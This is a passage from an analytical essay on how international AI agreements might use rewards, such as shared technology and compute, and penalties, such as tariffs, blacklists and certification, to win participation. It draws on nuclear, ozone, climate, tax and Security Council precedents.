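In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether civilian nuclear help leads to weapons, using more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Stafford and Trager cite two other studies with similar findings, one by Matthew Kroenig on sensitive nuclear assistance and one by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow on the IAEA's technical cooperation. But they add that Fuhrmann also found that signing the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme.

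Countries that receive help may differ from the rest in ways that affect these results. In another analysis of the same kind of agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers favour their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, other democracies. An enemy's enemy is often in a dangerous region, so it might have wanted a bomb even without a foreign reactor. Researchers can adjust for the threats they can measure, but probably not for all of them.

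Miller (2017), by contrast, found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons than states without them. He accepts that such programmes give a state more technical ability, but argues that they also attract monitoring that can expose secret weapons work, and that they leave the state more vulnerable to sanctions because it depends on foreign trade to run its reactors.

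Miller's finding is weaker than some of its supporters suggest. CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* points out that the annual probability of starting a weapons programme is more than twice as high in countries that have a power reactor operating or under construction. Both claims can be true, because so few countries have ever started weapons programmes that even a doubling of the rate may not be statistically significant.

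Fuhrmann and Miller also studied different things, cooperation agreements and energy programmes respectively. An agreement may cover training or research equipment for a country that never builds a power station, while a country with a large energy programme has inspectors in its plants and a lot to lose. Together, their results suggest that a reward is safer if recipients need continuing supplies, accept inspection and can't easily replace their suppliers. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, based on Miller's article, warns that the US has less influence over other countries' nuclear choices as its own nuclear industry declines. American AI companies could lose influence in the same way if Chinese competitors offered equally good models without conditions.

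### When a leader gains by sharing

Stafford and Trager wanted to know when a similar bargain could stop two states from racing to build transformative AI, a breakthrough big enough to change the strategic balance. In their model, one state starts ahead by some number of discoveries, and each period goes as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. Research may produce a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
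3. The leader decides whether to share any of its discoveries with the laggard.

A discovery is worth twice as much to the leader if the other state does not have it. Neither state knows which discovery will turn out to be transformative AI. The first state to reach transformative AI gains in every later period, and the other loses.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader does not share transformative AI itself. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to acting without a deal, which usually means racing.

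In one worked case, a state doing research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI. A discovery is worth 0.9 a period to a leader that keeps it and 0.45 to each state if they share it. Winning the race is worth 1 a period, and losing it reduces a state's payoff by 4. A leader that shares a discovery therefore gives up 0.45 in every later period, but in return it is certain to win. The laggard gives up its chance of winning, saves the cost of research and receives a steady supply of technology. Accidents also become less frequent because only one state is experimenting, so each state's expected loss from them falls from 0.5 a period to 0.25.

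Whether the leader and the laggard make the deal depends on the size of the gap between them. If the leader is one discovery ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking. At a gap of two, both accept the deal. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

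Higher stakes can make a deal easier. If the harm from losing the race is 1 instead of 4, the leader has less to fear and refuses to share, whatever the size of its lead. When ordinary AI advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops racing, in some cases without being offered anything, but no deal is possible if those advances are worth too much.

Cash is sometimes a poor substitute for technology in this model. If the leader pays the laggard to stop research, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to race again if the leader stops sharing. In other cases, only cash works. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a fund that pays poorer countries' costs.

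The deal can survive some secrecy. Even if the laggard can do research in secret, it may prefer not to, particularly when transformative AI is probably a long way off or accidents are likely to be severe. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals, though the deal may collapse by accident if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share.

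Sharing too much can start a race. In the worked case, a leader that shared one extra discovery would cut its lead from two discoveries to one, and the laggard would start racing. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn of the same danger in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, citing a different paper by Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe. They also worry that more competitors near the frontier would increase the pressure on developers to skip safety tests.

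The model gives only limited reason to expect such a deal in AI today. China's best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones, which may be too close for China to give up the race. Most other countries are so far behind that a leader has little reason to offer them technology in exchange for restraint. The deal might suit countries in between, perhaps France or the United Arab Emirates, which have developers with frontier ambitions. But the model measures the gap in discoveries, not months, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. It also assumes that a government would accept certain defeat in exchange for a steady supply of older technology. That is more plausible if transformative AI seems decades away than if it seems likely before the next election.

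### What AI proposals offer

Most proposals for rewards in AI involve benefit sharing, which means giving other states access to AI, compute or the gains from them. Dennis and colleagues divide it into sharing the resources developers need, sharing access to finished systems and sharing money. The table also includes joint laboratories and technical help.

| Offer | Who would mainly receive it | Likely condition | What the provider could take back |
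|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models over the internet | States without frontier developers | Safety standards and rules on use | All access, at once |
| Cloud compute | Researchers and companies in poorer states | Checks on what they run | All access, at once |
| Chips | States with their own data centres | Security rules and inspections | Future deliveries |
| A share of AI profits | Poorer states or their citizens | Often none | Future payments |
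| A joint laboratory | Every member | No frontier training elsewhere | Future discoveries |
| Technical help | States with few specialists | Membership, perhaps safety commitments | Future help |

Access to models is the easiest of these rewards to provide. Dennis and colleagues calculated in January 2025 that a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. Governments could subsidise subscriptions, as rich countries subsidise vaccines. Companies could also charge less in poorer countries, though customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Neither subsidies nor lower prices would do much for the third of the world's population that lacks reliable internet access.

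Compute is more flexible, since a recipient can use it to train, adapt or run a model. States could pool it, as European governments pooled their resources for particle physics at CERN. Cloud compute gives the provider more control than shipping chips does, because the provider can watch for the pattern of a large training run and cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

The best-known proposal for sharing profits is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Governments could instead tax the companies and pay into an international fund. Recipients might prefer money because they could spend it on anything, which makes it attractive as aid. But the Windfall Clause sets no conditions for the states that benefit, so it would give them no reason to restrain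 their developers.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 paper by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, makes the most far-reaching proposal: a highly secure laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above a computing threshold, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations. Meta used nearly 40 times that many to train Llama 3.1. Any state could join and share in the results, which the paper predicts would begin with scientific and medical breakthroughs and later include large economic gains. Outsiders would face export controls on advanced chips.

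Joining MAGIC would not give a state's scientists access to MAGIC's most sensitive research. The paper argues that having many states join the ban but few take part in the research would reduce the risk of leaks. Poorer states could find membership attractive, because they would give up little and gain a share of something they could not build themselves. The US and China would have to give up an industry they already lead in return for a share of discoveries that might never be made. The paper does not assess whether this is politically feasible, but suggests that the US and a few other countries could start with bans of their own.

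Technical help is a more modest reward. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson defend the IAEA as a model for AI, partly because it gives states and their industries technical support as well as inspecting them, and deals with uses of nuclear technology from medicine to agriculture. An AI agency could help members test models, secure data centres and train officials. This would also make members' AI safer, but a government that wanted frontier models would probably not accept such help as a substitute.

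Existing programmes require little restraint. In 2024 the US pledged $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries, and China promises "shared benefits" in its Global AI Governance Initiative. Dennis and colleagues see both as ways for the two powers to win partners. Neither can easily attach strict conditions while they compete for the same countries, because a country that disliked one offer could take the other.

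### Benefits that spread danger

A shared AI system, like a shared reactor, can be misused. A model that helps researchers design drugs might also help someone design a toxin, and a recipient of chips could train a model the agreement forbids. Dennis and colleagues recommend structured access, in which users reach a model through the developer's servers and the developer limits what they can change. Structured access is much safer than publishing the weights, but it leaves recipients dependent on a foreign company.

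Many governments want AI of their own partly to avoid that dependence. Dennis and colleagues warn that a provider might demand that a country use only the provider's cloud services or not develop competing models, or might withdraw a benefit the country had come to rely on. Members of an AI agreement would want to be able to withdraw benefits from a state that broke the rules, but they could use the same power to extract unrelated concessions. An independent body that decided when a member had broken the rules would reassure recipients, but the largest providers might not accept one.

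### Benefits that outsiders get anyway

Open-weight models reduce the value of access as a reward. If outsiders can get a fraction f of the benefit free, joining brings them only the rest, and full membership is stable only when

(1 − f) × b ≥ 2.5.

If free models provide 60 per cent of the benefit, b has to be at least 6.25. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama models.

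Compute is easier to withhold, because a free model is not much use to a country without the chips to run it. Another promising benefit is early warning of software flaws, which could give members a head start like the one defenders got from early access to Claude Mythos Preview. But members would sometimes want to warn outsiders too, since attackers can use a hacked computer in one country against another. Dennis and colleagues give a comparable example from space, where the US shares tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions.

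### Promises to share later

Many of the rewards for joining an AI agreement would come in the future, while members would have to restrain their developers now. States have good reason to doubt that the rewards will come. The UN has long set rich countries a target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded it. OpenAI once capped investors' returns, with any excess going to its non-profit parent, but abandoned the cap in 2025 when it restructured to raise money.

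Non-nuclear states have a similar complaint about the NPT, since the five nuclear-weapon states still have their arsenals more than half a century after the treaty entered into force. Regular instalments are more credible than a large reward at the end, because either side can stop when the other does, as in Stafford and Trager's model, and neither has much to lose at any one time. Cloud compute, technical help and access to current models can be provided in instalments, but a share in a future cure for cancer can't.

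### Joining for the benefit and cheating

A reward that is large enough to attract a state may be too small to keep it honest. In the ten-state example, a member that secretly stops restraining its developers saves 2.5 and keeps the benefit unless inspectors catch it. Suppose again that they catch a cheat half the time and wrongly accuse an honest member one time in twenty, and that an accused member loses the benefit. Cheating doesn't pay if

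(0.5 − 0.05) × b > 2.5, so b must be more than about 5.6.

This is more than twice the benefit needed to make states join. With a benefit between 2.5 and 5.6, all ten states could join the agreement and then cheat. If inspectors wrongly accused one honest member in ten, the benefit would have to be above 6.25 to deter cheating. In the earlier example, no fine could have worked at that error rate, but a large enough reward still works because honest members usually keep it.

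Withdrawing a benefit hurts only a state that still needs it. North Korea kept its scientists and its plutonium when it left the NPT, and a state that had received chips or model weights could keep using them after it was caught breaking the agreement. If it had only rented compute in another member's data centre, that member could cut off its access the same day.

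## Penalties for staying outside

Members of an AI agreement can also make it costly to stay outside, for example by taxing or refusing what outsiders sell. In the ten-state example, a state that leaves a full agreement goes from 6.5 to 9. Suppose that members share a benefit worth b with one another and impose a penalty that costs an outsider t. A member then stays if

6.5 + b ≥ 9 − t, so b + t must be at least 2.5.

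A benefit of 2.5 for joining, a penalty of 2.5 for staying outside, or a benefit of 1 combined with a penalty of 1.5 would have the same effect on a state's decision. The other members have to provide a benefit for as long as the agreement lasts, but a penalty that persuades every state to join places no burden on them, because no state is left to penalise.

If a state stays out anyway, the members have to carry out their threat, and that can hurt them too, because a country that bans an outsider's products has to do without them. With one state outside, the other nine get 5.5 each, and they would get 6.5 each if it joined. A ban that reduced each member's payoff by 0.5 might be worth imposing for a while to bring the state in, but one that reduced it by 2 would not be, and an outsider that could work this out would ignore the threat.

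The effectiveness of a penalty also depends on how many states impose it. Suppose each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 0.6. Four members can inflict 2.4, slightly less than the 2.5 that an outsider saves by not joining, so an agreement of four stays at four. Six members can inflict 3.6. Every remaining outsider then does better by joining and no member gains by leaving, so the agreement grows to include all ten states.

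Penalties make sense only against a state that could end them by joining. China cannot join the Council of Europe's AI convention without the consent of every party, so a tariff on China for being outside it would only punish China. A state that is free to join but objects to the agreement might retaliate instead of joining.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the most successful treaty with a penalty for countries that stay outside it. Governments adopted it on 16 September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy ozone. CFCs were then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The protocol entered into force in January 1989, and every country had joined by 2009, according to the WTO.

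The original trade rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, came in stages:

1. Within a year of the protocol's entry into force, parties had to ban imports of the controlled gases from non-parties.
2. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could not export the gases to non-parties.
3. Within three years, the parties had to list products containing the gases. Any party that didn't object to the list then had a year to ban imports of those products from non-parties.

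The parties also considered banning goods that outsiders had made with the gases but that no longer contained them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible.

A non-party could escape the trade rules by reporting its data and convincing the parties that it was fully complying with the protocol's controls. This gave even an excluded state a reason to comply. The parties later amended the article so that, according to UNEP, a state counts as a non-party for any gas whose controls it has not accepted. It therefore can't join the treaty and ignore later additions.

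The trade ban was credible because members lost little by enforcing it. They were already giving up CFCs, and refusing foreign ones protected their own manufacturers of substitutes. The ban also prevented leakage, since a chemical company could not move to a non-party and sell back to its old customers. Brack reports that the negotiators later disagreed about the ban's purpose. Some thought it was mainly meant to maximise participation, while others saw participation as a side effect of stopping industry from moving.

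Members also paid poorer countries to take part. In 1990 they set up the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries with the costs of switching to other chemicals. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* says the fund was meant to encourage these countries to sign. They also had extra time to phase out the gases. China and India had large home markets and could make their own CFCs, so the trade ban was a weaker threat to them, and both held out for money. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

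The trade ban therefore probably did most to bring in smaller countries that relied on members for supplies or customers, and much less to bring in China and India. Nobody can measure its effect precisely, because the fund, the extra time and the ban all applied while most countries were joining. The OECD counted the fund and the trade restrictions among the protocol's innovations.

CFCs were also an easier problem than most. A few companies made most of the world's supply, and they were developing substitutes. The American government estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to Americans than it cost, even if no other country did the same. In the terms of the ten-state example, the US got back more than 3.5 from its own restraint. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) noted that participation was nearly universal, with 170 parties, but she described the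 case as "remarkably particular" in her subtitle. A cap on frontier AI training would be much more expensive than giving up CFCs, and a government that accepted one would have no comparable substitute.

### Climate clubs

Nobody has tried a trade penalty of this kind on a problem as costly as climate change, but the economist William Nordhaus modelled one in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He proposed that a group of countries each adopt a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions, through a tax or tradable permits, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. The tariff would be meant to make countries join, so it would not need to match the emissions from making each product.

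Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. For each combination, he looked for a group that no set of regions could gain from joining or leaving together.

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on outsiders | Regions in the club, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, unstable |
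| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, unstable |

At a carbon price of $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region. A higher carbon price makes joining much more expensive but doesn't change the cost of the tariff, so more regions choose to pay the tariff. Fewer countries then impose it, so it costs outsiders less. When Nordhaus ran the model without a tariff, starting with a group of the rich countries that had accepted targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the group always collapsed.

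At $25 a ton and without a tariff, the US would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club. With a 2 per cent tariff and every other region inside, staying out would cost it about $10 billion a year in lost trade gains, so it would join. With a 4 per cent tariff and only the other rich countries as members, joining would be worth $44.1 billion a year more than staying out, largely because the US could then put its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders.

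The threat of tariffs is credible because a large economy can gain from a small tariff when foreign sellers cut their prices to keep their customers. Nordhaus contrasts this with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which raise energy prices in Europe. But he assumes that outsiders don't retaliate and that governments first amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. China answered American tariffs in 2025 with its own tariffs and with export controls on rare earths, minerals that many high-technology products need. Such retaliation could easily cancel the gain from a small tariff. Nordhaus presents the club as an extended example, not a specific proposal, and warns of the danger to the trading system.

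A tariff linked to emissions would be less disruptive but have less effect on participation. Nordhaus points out that the US exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a duty on the carbon in its exports would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. A duty on the AI in traded goods would have the same weakness, since it would not cover AI that a state used at home or in its armed forces.

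Asking less of most countries might also help. Iverson (2024) modelled a club with two tiers, in which second-tier countries avoid the tariff by charging a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. With only the US and the EU in the stable first tier, the club achieved a third of the globally optimal emissions cuts, four and a half times as much as countries would achieve by acting separately. An AI agreement could similarly require strict licensing in the leading developers' home states and basic testing everywhere else, though this assumes that the leading states want to be in the first tier.

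### Financial blacklists

A penalty can also work without governments imposing it. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also covers terrorist financing. It evaluates countries and publishes two lists. The grey list names countries with serious weaknesses that have promised to fix them. The blacklist, which includes Iran and North Korea, names those that are not cooperating, and FATF asks other states to take countermeasures against them.

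Grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions, and any effect it has comes through banks. They may close accounts or demand more paperwork because dealing with a grey-listed country has become riskier and more expensive. They do this to protect themselves, so no government has to pay for the penalty or find the political will to maintain it.

Estimates of the damage from grey-listing vary widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), a study for the International Monetary Fund of 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country was grey-listed. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026) found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. The second study deliberately measured only the added effect of the formal listing, excluding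 money that investors had already withdrawn during the evaluation, which may explain part of the difference.

Other work has found little or no effect, and Lagarda and Verastegui note that results depend on which countries and listings researchers include. We might expect a small effect because banks have to consult many other lists and can buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers, which are more informative than a label on a whole country.

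Listing seems to produce new laws. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing significantly increased the number of states that had made terrorist financing a crime. A government that expects to lose foreign money might pass such a law even if the loss would be small. But having a law doesn't show that police and courts use it. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance while doing them real economic harm. An AI agreement that judged states by their statutes could similarly lead many states to pass testing laws while few had competent testers.

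Grey-listed states complain that listing harms them and that it is political. None of the 19 jurisdictions on the grey list in February 2021 was a full member of FATF with a say in its decisions. Pakistan, which was on the list from 2018 to 2022, accused India of using FATF for political ends. India's foreign minister gave the accusation some support in 2021 when he credited his government with keeping Pakistan on the list. FATF has since grey-listed two of its own members, Turkey and South Africa, so membership does not guarantee protection.

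Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after countries came off the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. This weakens a listed country's incentive to reform. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in the economies most open to trade and foreign capital. A list of states with poor AI safety would probably hurt Malaysia, which depends on foreign investment in data centres, much more than the US or China.

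### The global minimum tax

The global minimum tax has a penalty that brings in money for the countries that impose it. Under rules drawn up through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent on their profits in every country where they operate. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. Leaving aside some allowances, it owes another €10 million, and three rules decide who collects it:

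- The low-tax country can collect the money itself through a domestic top-up tax.
- If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can collect it under the income inclusion rule.
- If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

The low-tax country therefore gains little by staying out, because the company pays the €10 million anyway, either to that country's treasury or to another's. Countries that adopt the rules sacrifice nothing by enforcing them, so they have every reason to carry out the threat.

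The US Congress never adopted the rules, but the second and third would still have let other countries tax American companies' profits. In 2025 congressional Republicans drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule. They dropped it after the G7 agreed that June to exempt companies with an American parent.

On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that the 147 countries and territories in the wider tax negotiations had accepted the exemption. The official reason, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), is that existing US law taxes domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. Any country with a suitable tax system can apply for the same treatment, but the accounting network RSM notes that only the US qualified at the time. Republican tax leaders praised the deal (Grant Thornton, *Taxwriters cheer OECD Pillar 2 deal but will watch implementation*).

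The exemption covers the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, but American companies still owe domestic top-up taxes in the countries where they earn their profits, according to EY (2026). Alvarez & Marsal (2026) expects these taxes to become the main way to enforce the minimum in most cases. The two rules the members gave up applied to profits earned outside their own territory.

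The US has minimum taxes of its own, so the exemption partly recognises similar rules, as the Montreal Protocol did when it exempted non-parties that complied. But the Montreal parties judged compliance from data that a country reported, while the US got its exemption after threatening to tax the other side's investors. A powerful outsider can make a penalty expensive for the countries that impose it, even when the penalty is meant to raise revenue for them. If members of an AI agreement tried to penalise the US over how it regulates laboratories in California, they should expect a similar response. They would have a stronger case for requiring tests of any American model sold in their own markets.

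### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) combines several of these ideas in a proposal for an International AI Organization. Like FATF, the organization would assess countries rather than individual companies. It would certify a country whose government had adopted agreed minimum standards and could enforce them. Members would restrict trade with uncertified countries.

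The scheme would work as follows:

1. The organisation would set standards together with national regulators. One version would require each country to license frontier models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train large models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Each country's own regulator would inspect its companies. A small state could ask the organisation to do this for it.
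3. The organisation would check the country's laws and its ability to enforce them.
4. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips and models to those countries.

Leaving inspection to national regulators is meant to protect commercial and military secrets, since no foreign official would need to enter an American or Chinese laboratory. But the certificate is then only as reliable as the regulator, because a government that wanted its companies to win the race could pass the required laws but enforce them weakly.

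Much of the design comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses countries against the same standards, and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the US if it finds that country's oversight inadequate. China and the EU have related rules, so a country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

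As evidence that such systems work, Trager and colleagues cite the fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even as passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this improvement. Trager and colleagues also report that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but concede that the effect on money laundering is hard to assess.

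A certifier would first have to decide which laws count as equivalent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the twenty jurisdictions regulate similar subjects in structurally different ways. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, 15 describe it in words or name the kind of content it produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself, together with a numerical threshold. A certifier could instead look at results, such as whether regulators have ever stopped an unsafe release, but that would require more judgement and invite more complaints like Pakistan's.

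### The largest market

Trager and colleagues suggest making certification conditional on enforcing the trade restrictions. A country that went on buying uncertified AI would lose its own certificate. Normally each member would prefer to leave the penalising to others, but under this rule a member that did nothing would face the restrictions itself.

They warn that the departure of a few key markets could unravel the arrangement. In the ten-state example, suppose exclusion from the largest state's market costs an outsider 2, and exclusion from each of the other nine costs 0.2. With all ten inside, a small state that left would face a penalty of 2 + (8 × 0.2), or 3.6, so it would stay. But the largest state would face a penalty of only 9 × 0.2, or 1.8, and would save 2.5 by leaving. After it left, a small state would face a penalty of only 1.6 for leaving, so it would leave too. Others would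 follow until only four remained.

The member with the largest market is the most important enforcer and also has the least to fear from the others. The US, which stayed out of the Paris Declaration, is roughly in this position. The EU's market is also very large, so its members and a few allies could impose a serious penalty on most countries. They would have much less power over the US, particularly if their own companies relied on American models.

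### What a border check can catch

Aviation rules are easy to enforce because an aircraft has to land somewhere. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say export controls would have to evolve to deal with it. How much a member state could block depends on the form the AI arrives in.

**Goods that contain AI**, such as cars, robots and medical scanners, pass through customs. Many already need safety approval before sale, so a regulator could require manufacturers to declare which models the goods contain and where those models were trained, and could check the software in a sample. Goods that a company designed with the help of AI are much harder to identify. A bridge part looks the same whichever model calculated its dimensions. The ozone treaty's members faced a similar problem with goods made using CFCs and gave up on it.

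**Online services** don't pass through customs, but regulators can fairly easily find a provider that wants paying customers. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, made changes, and restored it about four weeks later. Some Italians got round the block by disguising their location, but the company still had a reason to reach an agreement with the regulator. A member could add to the pressure by ordering banks and app stores not to deal with an uncertified provider.

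**Open-weight models** are the hardest to stop. At two bytes each, Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit a second can carry that in

810 × 8 ÷ 1 = 6,480 seconds, or 1.8 hours.

A compressed version of the model, with half a byte per parameter, would take less than half an hour to transfer. Encryption makes the file's contents unreadable to anyone monitoring the connection, and a traveller could also carry the file on a pocket-sized drive. When Italy acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download its models' weights.

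A member would therefore have to police the use of open-weight models, not their entry. It could require companies to record every model they use and where it came from. Trager and colleagues mention the Forest Stewardship Council's certificates, which are used to track timber through each certified company that handles it, and say that methods for marking digital files exist. Banks, hospitals and large software companies would mostly comply, because they have auditors and a lot to lose. But someone can alter a model and publish it under another name, and a criminal group would keep no records.

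These checks would do more to reduce an outsider's income than to keep its AI out. A developer that sells online access or AI-equipped cars would lose customers, and its government might decide that certification was worth having. But the people most likely to misuse an open-weight model could still get it. If members mainly wanted protection, they would need better defences as well as trade restrictions.

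Nordhaus's uniform tariff would avoid the detection problem. Customs officers can usually find out which country a shirt came from, even though they can't tell which model helped to design it. A tariff on all of an outsider's goods would hurt that country even if every dangerous model crossed the border unnoticed, and the members could set it as high as they needed.

International trade law is a bigger obstacle to such a tariff than to restrictions on AI products. Trager and colleagues argue that product restrictions could qualify under existing exceptions for protecting life and health or essential security interests. To rely on the health exception, members would have to show that the restrictions contributed to safety and that no reasonably available alternative would restrict trade less. A ban on untested medical AI might pass. Showing that a tariff on shirts was necessary to make AI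 safe would be much harder, which is why Nordhaus wanted governments to change the law first. The US and China would both have to agree to that change, although they are the outsiders the tariff would most need to influence.

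## Covering states that have not joined

A tariff can make it expensive to stay outside an AI agreement, but it doesn't make the agreement's rules binding on outsiders. Under Article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that is not a party to it unless that state consents. If ten states agreed to license every frontier training run, an eleventh that trained a frontier model without a licence would break no law.

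Under Article 35 of the convention, a state outside a treaty takes on a duty only if it expressly accepts it in writing, but under Article 36 it is presumed to consent to a right unless it indicates otherwise. Members could therefore give an outsider a right to early warnings about dangerous AI without its signature, but they could require it to report its own accidents only if it agreed in writing. Under Article 38, a treaty's rule can also bind outsiders by becoming customary law, which happens once most states follow it in the belief that the law requires them to. That usually takes many years, and a state that objects from the start can normally stay exempt.

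A 1986 convention applies almost the same rule to treaties involving international organisations. According to *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a legal commentary, the convention's drafters hardly disputed the principle and argued mostly about its consequences and exceptions. Governments have found several ways to cover states that have not joined a treaty, either within the rule or by working around it.

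| Arrangement | What the outsider accepts | What it gets | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | Laws against private trade in weapons of mass destruction | Technical help, if it asks | A Council committee, mainly from states' own reports |
| Port inspections | Members' safety standards for ships entering their ports | Access to those ports | Inspectors in each port |
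| EU AI Act | EU rules for AI sold or used in the EU | Access to the EU market | The European Commission and national regulators |
| Cooperating status in a fisheries body | Catch limits and monitoring | A seat without a vote, and often a quota | The body's members, every year |
| Adherence to missile export guidelines | The members' export rules | Briefings, and sometimes relief from sanctions | No inspectorate |
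| India's nuclear exemption | Inspection of its civilian reactors, and several promises | Foreign uranium and reactors | The IAEA, at civilian sites only |

### Duties imposed by the Security Council

Every state that joins the UN agrees in the UN Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions, so the Council can bind a state that had no vote on a decision. The Council has 15 members, and a binding resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the US, China, Russia, Britain or France. Chapter VII of the Charter lets the Council act against threats to peace, and its decisions override a state's other treaty obligations.

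The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) used Chapter VII to set general rules for every country, whereas the Council normally uses it against a particular government or in a particular conflict. States must not support private groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must outlaw such groups' activities. They must also secure related materials, police their borders and license exports. These duties apply to India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although the resolution doesn't require them to disarm.

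According to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), this was only the second time the Council had legislated in this way, the first being after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US and Britain discussed the early drafts, then agreed a text with the other three permanent members before showing it to the rest of the Council. More than 30 other states commented at an open meeting. India objected that the Council was taking on wider powers to legislate for everyone and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Pakistan feared that the resolution could be used to justify force, and Britain replied that any enforcement would need a new decision. The Council, including Pakistan, adopted the resolution unanimously.

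States have been slow to carry out Resolution 1540. They had six months to submit their first reports, but more than 21 years later eight of the 193 UN members still had not done so, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Security Council* (2025). Only 39 had submitted a voluntary action plan. These figures count only submitted paperwork, so they are weak evidence of whether a country's border guards would recognise a shipment of centrifuge parts.

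The committee has little power to check whether states comply. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* notes that the resolution requires no sanctions and that the committee's experts have no mandate to approach a government unprompted. States must adopt "appropriate" and "effective" laws but disagree about what those words mean. The Council asked the committee to consider a technical guide in 2011, and the committee approved one on export controls in 2025. Some governments also lack the staff to do much. In a survey of national contact points, many of the 34 respondents had difficulty with reporting and were unsure of their role.

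Resolution 1540 already covers a small part of the AI problem. It requires states to outlaw the private development of biological weapons, whether or not the developer uses AI. But it requires them to control related technology only if a treaty, another multilateral arrangement or a national control list covers it, so the duty would apply to a model's weights only if one of these covered them. Pakistan argued in 2004 that closed groups of exporting states could not impose their lists on others, and states outside an AI agreement would probably say the same about its members' list of dangerous models.

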